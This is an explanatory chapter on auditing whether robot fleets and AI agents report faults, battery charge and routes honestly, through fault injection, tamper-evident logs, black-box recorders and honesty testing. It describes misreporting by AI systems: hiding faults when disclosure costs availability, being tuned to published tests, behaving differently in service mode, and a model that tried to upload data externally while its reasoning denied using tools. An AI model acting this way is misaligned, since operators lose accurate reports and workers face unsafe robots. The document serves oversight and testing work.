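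Public demonstrations of compatibility can show that robots communicate without showing that their reports are true. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024) describes eight robots from different manufacturers sharing a 500-square-metre test field in Dortmund under one control system in April 2024. The robots could evidently exchange orders and positions, but the demonstration didn't show whether their battery figures were right. Testers may soon have another format to check, because DIN's *ISO/FDIS 21423* (2026) lists the final draft of an international standard on communication for industrial mobile robots.

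Conformance tests do not detect false values in a valid message. The message T-117 sent from the top of the ramp, with its empty error list, would pass all of them even if the robot's brake were worn.

### Running the battery flat

To test a charge reading, a technician fits an independent current meter to the battery cable, charges the battery fully, and then discharges it until it is empty, noting the reported charge along the way. Only then can the technician calculate the true charge at each point, by dividing the ampere-hours left at that point by the total delivered. If the battery delivered 32 Ah in total and had 8 Ah left when the screen showed 45 percent, the true charge was 25 percent and the signed error (reported minus measured charge) was +20 percentage points.

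The sign separates flattery from noise, as two invented robots show.

| Robot | Errors at five checks, in points | Average size of error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6, −5, +4, −7, +2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| B | +5, +4, +6, +3, +6 | 4.8 | +4.8 |

A vendor could truthfully report an average error of 4.8 points for both robots, even though robot A's meter is noisy and robot B's always reads too high. Robot B's bias could still be due to neglect, so the tester then has to search the logs for a better estimate that the system had but didn't display.

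Testing one robot reveals little about the fleet. If ten robots have an average signed error of +4.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5, the 95 percent interval for the fleet's average error runs from about 1 to 8 points, so the fleet's meters read too high on average, though perhaps only slightly.

A steady discharge test in a warm workshop doesn't show the voltage drop that occurs when a robot with a cold battery climbs a ramp, so the technician should repeat part of the test with a loaded robot where it normally works.

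Carmakers already face a check of this kind. Under a United Nations regulation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, authorities use statistics to check whether the battery-health display in a type of car is accurate, and use data collected remotely to judge how well the batteries last. *Experimental Application of the Global Technical Regulation on In-Vehicle Battery Durability* (Patrone and Paffumi, 2023) works through the accuracy check with a displayed health of 78 percent and a measured health of 73.4 percent. The difference of 4.6 points was within the 5-point limit, so it passed.

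That calculation used the same pair of values for all three cars. When Patrone and Paffumi simulated cars that varied around roughly this gap, 5 percent of the samples passed after three cars, but 65 percent had passed by the sixteenth car. A display that reads 4.6 points too high therefore has a good chance of eventually passing. A robot buyer could set a stricter limit for the average signed error, say 2 points, and a looser one for single readings.

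Robot fleets could also copy a "readiness status" proposed for the car rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 22* describes it as showing whether the conditions for an accurate battery health calculation exist, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a July 2026 working draft that keeps it. If a robot hasn't had a full charge for weeks, this flag would warn the technician that "81 percent" is based on limited data.

### Injecting faults

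Fault injection means deliberately causing a known fault to see whether and how the system reports it. A missed fault can have different explanations depending on where the tester introduces it. If a technician fits a worn brake pad, the test covers the whole path from the pad to Dana's screen, and a miss may come from an inaccurate sensor rather than dishonest reporting. If the technician instead feeds the software a reading of 2 millimetres, the evidence is certainly in the system, so it is dishonest to still report "Ready" on the screen.

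A simulation can run thousands of fault injections overnight, including a brake failure on a ramp full of people. But a simulated robot has only the faults and side effects that its programmers thought of. For example, a simulated loose cable may stop sending data, while a real one cuts in and out and sends partly correct values.

On a real robot, a technician can unplug a sensor, tape over part of a scanner's window, install an old battery or switch off the wireless link. Brake faults are best tested on a level, fenced floor, with the robot carrying no load. Hardware tests usually introduce faults suddenly, so they tend to miss slow ones, such as a brake pad wearing down over months. The tester can imitate this wear by lowering the pad thickness reading a little each day.

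Some runs should contain no fault, and the people who score the reports shouldn't know which runs these are. Otherwise, a fleet that displayed a warning at all times would get a perfect score. With 120 faults and 80 fault-free runs, the results might look like this:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-disclosure rate | Undisclosed faults divided by injected faults | 6 of 120, or 5% |
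| False-alarm rate | Fault-free runs with a fault report, divided by all fault-free runs | 4 of 80, or 5% |
| Delay to disclosure | Time from the first evidence in the log to the report | Half within 8 seconds, 90% within 70 |
| Signed battery error | Reported charge minus measured charge | +4.8 points |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between stated probability and outcome | 0.098 |

The tester should calculate the first three separately for each recipient, because a fault that reached the technician's inbox within 8 seconds may never have reached Dana. The delay has to cover all 120 faults, including the six that nobody disclosed. Otherwise, a fleet could improve its average by never reporting the slow cases.

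When failures are rare, the Brier score barely penalizes overclaiming, so it should be paired with a second measure. If a robot completes 90 of 100 jobs and gives a 90 percent chance of success every time, it scores 0.090. If it gives 99 percent every time, a serious overclaim, it scores 0.098, which is only slightly worse. Comparing the average stated probability with the success rate shows the overclaim clearly, as 99 percent against 90. The Brier score is better at rewarding robots that tell easy jobs from hard ones. A robot that also completes 90 of 100 jobs, but gives 95 percent for 80 of them and completes 76, and gives 70 percent for the other 20 and completes 14, scores 0.080.

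### How many faults are enough

If a fleet fails to disclose 1 percent of faults, the chance that it will disclose 300 in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. A test with no missed disclosure in 300 faults therefore makes a true rate above 1 percent implausible. In general, the upper limit *p* at 95 percent confidence after *n* faults without a miss is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

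If the robots report all 20 faults in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 faults without a miss. With 300 faults, the limit is 1 percent if the robots miss none and 1.6 percent if they miss one.

The calculation assumes independent trials. Unplugging the same cable 300 times on the same software is close to one trial, since a program that reports the fault once will probably report it every time. A better test might use ten kinds of fault with 30 variations each. The limit for all of them together is 1 percent, but for any single kind it is 9.5 percent. So if one kind, such as oil on the brake disc, causes most of the real brake failures at a site, the 1 percent limit is too low there.

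The limit also applies only to faults like those injected. If nobody tested oil on the disc, 300 successes with other faults don't show whether the robots would report it correctly. A software update can also change how the robots report faults, so the site should repeat at least a sample of the tests afterwards.

### Announced paths, driven paths and independent sensors

Robots that plan their own routes must include a planned path in each VDA 5050 state message, along with nearby waypoints and an estimated arrival time for each. A site can record these messages and check where the robot was at the estimated times. If T-117 reported that it would reach a junction at 03:40:15 but was still 2 metres away then, the report was inaccurate.

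A robot that announces one route and takes another may still have been honest, because somebody could have stepped in front of it after it sent the message. The serious cases are those in which the planning software had already dropped the route when the robot announced it. Finding them requires the planner's log as well as a record of the path the robot took.

This comparison covers only what the robot told the fleet control, which may differ from what it showed Dana. A camera beside the aisle can record both the turn light or floor arrow and the turn that followed. The record of the driven path also needs to come from outside the robot, because a robot that has mistaken one aisle for the next will report a path that matches its plan.

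Independent sensors can check many reports. A floor scale at Dock 4 can confirm a delivery, and an accelerometer strapped to the robot can measure how hard it brakes. But these sensors have errors of their own, and even good ones produce false mismatches if their clocks disagree with the robot's. If a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a half-second clock difference makes its reported position appear wrong by 0.75 metres. Outside sensors also cannot show whether the system had better evidence than it reported.

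### Auditing logs that the vendor can't alter

An auditor picks random moments from the past month, uses the logs to reconstruct what evidence the system held at each, and compares this with what the screens showed. Picking only accidents would leave out every dishonest report that did no harm. For each report that fails, the auditor can note whether it overclaimed or left something out, as Smyth and colleagues did with software agents. As with injected faults, if 300 randomly chosen green lights all agree with the logs, fewer than about 1 percent of the month's green lights are likely to contradict them.

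All this assumes that nobody has edited the logs. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, describes a format that exposes changes through a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a record, and changing one digit of the record gives a completely different code. Each record's hash also depends on the one before:

$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(v_i,\; i,\; h_{i-1},\; u_i)$$

SHA256 computes the hash, *v* is the format version, *i* is the record's number, *h*<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous record's hash and *u* is the content. If somebody changes the deceleration in a failed brake test from 0.9 to 1.5, the record no longer matches its hash. If they also recompute that hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy in the next record.

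Li corrupted records 412 times in logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, and the software detected every case. The method should produce a perfect score, so this result mainly confirms that the program works. The format took up 1.72 percent more storage than a plain log. The first version is too slow for a busy fleet because it rechecks the whole log before adding each record. It needed 52 seconds to write 500 records one at a time.

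A vendor who controls the whole log can still change one record and recompute every hash after it. The site can detect this by storing some hashes where the vendor can't change them. For example, the fleet control can send the last hash of each day to the workers' safety representative. Any later change to that day's records would produce a final hash that doesn't match the representative's copy.

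A hash chain protects a false record just as well as a true one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) likens an operator's own log to the logbook an aircraft's crew writes, and contrasts it with a flight recorder that an outside manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The paper recommends using both kinds of record together. In a robot fleet, the robot's manufacturer has its own interest in the result, so the sealed recorder should come from a different company.

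### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots. They named it the ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to use social robots without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves. The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, actual movements and decisions, each with a date and time. The suggested interval is 2 seconds for movements and short-range sensor readings, and 10 seconds for camera pictures.

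Several details would limit the draft's use for checking status reports. T-117's worn brake takes 1.7 seconds to stop the robot from 1.5 metres per second, so a whole brake test can fall between two records. The draft has a field for text that the robot displays or speaks, but none for fault codes or lights, though manufacturers can define extra fields. Every field in the operating records is optional except times, sizes and a checksum. Even battery level is optional, and the draft's example gives it as 255 without stating a scale. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against deliberate changes.

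When a recorder's memory is full, new data overwrites the oldest. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. If a robot with a 30-second recorder hit someone and kept driving, it would overwrite the evidence before anyone could secure it.

#### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project led from Bristol and Oxford, tested the recorder by staging accidents and having volunteers investigate them. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the first, in which a neighbour finds an elderly man on his kitchen floor while a care robot wanders around. The robot was supposed to call for help if he stopped moving and apparently hadn't, so this was a missed disclosure. Two investigators who didn't know the plot correctly worked out the robot's role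 from the scene, the recorder's data and interviews with witnesses who weren't always reliable.

RoboTIPS (2025) reports that a different pair of investigators also succeeded when the team repeated the accident in July 2022, and that investigators found the cause of a toy robot dog's misbehaviour in June 2023. In the toy dog case, the team staged only the investigation, because acting out a child's distress would have been unethical.

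*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents staged in a mock warehouse. A volunteer played Paul, a worker wearing a powered suit that helps with lifting. In the first accident, Paul gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls. In the second, Paul is lifting boxes alone when the suit freezes and a box hits him in the face. The team had cut the suit's power on purpose. The suit's recorder saved 12 values a second, and all of them had dropped to zero at the time of the second accident, so the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed.

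The investigators were much less certain about the scuffle. The recorder showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from saving the muscle-sensor data. Winfield, Webb and colleagues call the zeros for arm movement unambiguous, but also report that a row of zeros could mean a fault in the recorder. The investigators therefore recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry showing that the robot is on and working. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

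These trials are good evidence that investigators can use such a recorder, and they exposed flaws that a desk study might have missed. But no team investigated the same accident without the recorder's data, so the trials can't show how much the recorder helped. The lead investigator in the warehouse trial had co-authored earlier research on robot accident investigation with members of the project. A team without ties to the project might find the data harder to interpret, and even this team asked for better ways to display them.

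*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a successor for systems in which several agents act together. Its record is meant to show how much each agent contributed to an accident, which could help when the robot, the fleet control and a language model all handled the same brake warning.

### When disclosure has a price

A robot that reports a serious fault may have to stop work, which costs money. To find out whether this affects the reports, a tester can inject the same 200 faults under two conditions. In one, reporting a fault takes the robot out of service and lowers the fleet's availability. In the other, a spare robot takes over and the lost time doesn't count against availability. The system has to learn which condition applies as it would in normal use, for example through the fleet control's settings or a language model's instructions. The tester runs the trials in random order and keeps everything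 else the same.

Suppose the system discloses 170 faults (85 percent) when disclosure is costly and 190 (95 percent) when it is free. The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200} + \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.030$$

The 95 percent interval for the 10-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 16 points (1.96 standard errors either way), so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 trials per condition, the interval would run from −2 to 22 points, and the tester couldn't rule out chance. In a fleet with 20 brake faults a year, a 10-point gap would mean two more undisclosed faults each year.

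Because each fault occurs under both conditions, the tester can also compare the results fault by fault. If the system disclosed 24 faults only when disclosure had no downside for it and 4 only when disclosure had one, the gap is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to between 5 and 15.

A gap in reporting between the two conditions can have an innocent cause if the faults are uncertain. With the costs used in the section on fault detection, a system should report a motor fault when its probability is above 2.4 percent. If a false alarm takes the robot out of service for an hour, the threshold rises to 23 percent. A well-designed system would then report a 10 percent chance of a motor fault in the first case but not in the second. The test should therefore use faults with overwhelming evidence, such as a brake that has failed three tests in a row. The tester should also check that the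 logs contain the same evidence in both conditions, because otherwise the system may have failed to detect the fault rather than failed to disclose it.

This test suits language models and learned controllers, whose training may have rewarded them for finished work. Software with fixed rules will show no gap unless a programmer has made the report depend on cost. The vendor's interest could still have shaped those rules, including the choice of error levels. To check for this, an auditor has to compare the error levels of equally dangerous faults and see which levels changed after the contract began to pay for availability.

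### Honesty bugs

In October 2026, researchers proposed making honesty a standard part of software testing. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define an honesty bug as a defect in which a language model, or an agent built on one, makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgment at the time. The definition applies only where the system has a duty to communicate faithfully, so bluffing in a game doesn't count. In symbols, a report *y* in a situation *x* contains an honesty bug if

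$$F(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad S(j_p, p) \neq S(y, p) \;\text{ for some statement } p$$

F(x) is 1 when faithful communication is required. S(j<sub>p</sub>, p) is 1 if the model's last judgment before reporting affirmed the statement and 0 if it denied it. S(y, p) is defined the same way for the report.

The difficulty is finding out what the judgment was. Xiao and colleagues accept only the model's original reasoning text from the same run as direct evidence, and exclude summaries and explanations written afterwards. Follow-up questions can provide indirect evidence, but the tester must justify treating a later answer as the earlier judgment. Without enough evidence, the verdict is "inconclusive".

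Suppose a language model writes the operator's message about T-117, and the fleet control log shows that its brake has just failed a test. The statement *p* is "the brake passed its test".

| Model's reasoning before the report | Report | Honesty bug? | Honest given the system's evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The brake test failed" | "Brake test passed" | Yes | No |
| Not available | "Brake test passed" | Inconclusive | No |
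| "The brake test passed", after misreading the log | "Brake test passed" | No | No |
| "The brake test failed" | "Battery 62%, destination Dock 4" | No, because nothing explicit conflicts | No |

All four reports could lead the operator to leave the robot at work on the ramp, but only one is certainly an honesty bug. Xiao and colleagues exclude omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence from their definition of an honesty bug to keep it clear. Comparing reports with the logs is therefore the better test for deciding whether to accept a fleet. Identifying honesty bugs is more useful afterwards, for repairs. In the first row, the fault is in how the model reports, while in the third, someone should check how the log reached the model.

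The proposal contains no experiments yet, and its direct evidence can be misleading. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which a model tried to upload data to an outside server while its reasoning described answering without using any tools. They also warn developers against training a model directly on the reasoning the test examines, because the model may learn to obscure it, in which case detecting fewer bugs would be a bad sign.

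One of their suggestions, metamorphic testing, can help check whether reports stay honest when disclosure would hurt the vendor. A tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. Whether the brake failed doesn't depend on what the vendor loses by reporting it, so a report that changes with the size of that loss is a possible honesty bug, which the reasoning may then confirm.

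### Objections to testing

Vendors can tune their systems to known tests. A robot that has learned to report every fault on a published list is safer than it was, but its score on that list no longer predicts how it will handle other faults. A tester can measure the problem by keeping some faults secret. If a fleet discloses 98 of 100 published faults and 80 of 100 secret ones, the gap is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 26, and the published score is too high to rely on. Tests should also take place during ordinary shifts, because software can easily recognise an empty robot in service mode.

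One reason to inject faults deliberately is that some rarely occur on their own. A fleet with 20 brake faults a year would take 15 years to produce 300 of them. But injection can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so sites should also audit the reports that preceded every real breakdown and near miss, and add each new kind of fault to the test list.

If each injection on a real robot takes two people 10 minutes, 300 injections take 100 working hours, or 5,000 euros at 50 euros an hour, plus the robot's lost work. That may be too much for a small site with five robots, and it would make more sense for an independent laboratory to test each model once and for the site to repeat 20 or 30 injections. Keeping logs is cheap by comparison. If 40 robots each send a 2-kilobyte message every 5 seconds, a year of messages takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk.

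Access to the vendor's logs is the hardest problem, because money alone doesn't solve it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that outside investigators often depend on a provider's voluntary cooperation for lasting evidence. A vendor may also have good reasons to refuse, such as trade secrets or other customers' data in the same files. A contract can name an independent auditor who reads the full logs and gives the site only the findings. This is much easier to negotiate before buying the robots than after an accident.

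A site without such a contract can still record messages passing through its own broker, measure batteries and brakes, and ask coworkers what they understand. These checks test whether reports are accurate and understood, but they often can't show whether the reports are honest. If the screen showed "Ready" when the brake was worn, the manager can prove that the report was wrong but may not be able to prove that the system had evidence of the wear. The audit should then record "inconclusive", and nobody should count that as a pass.
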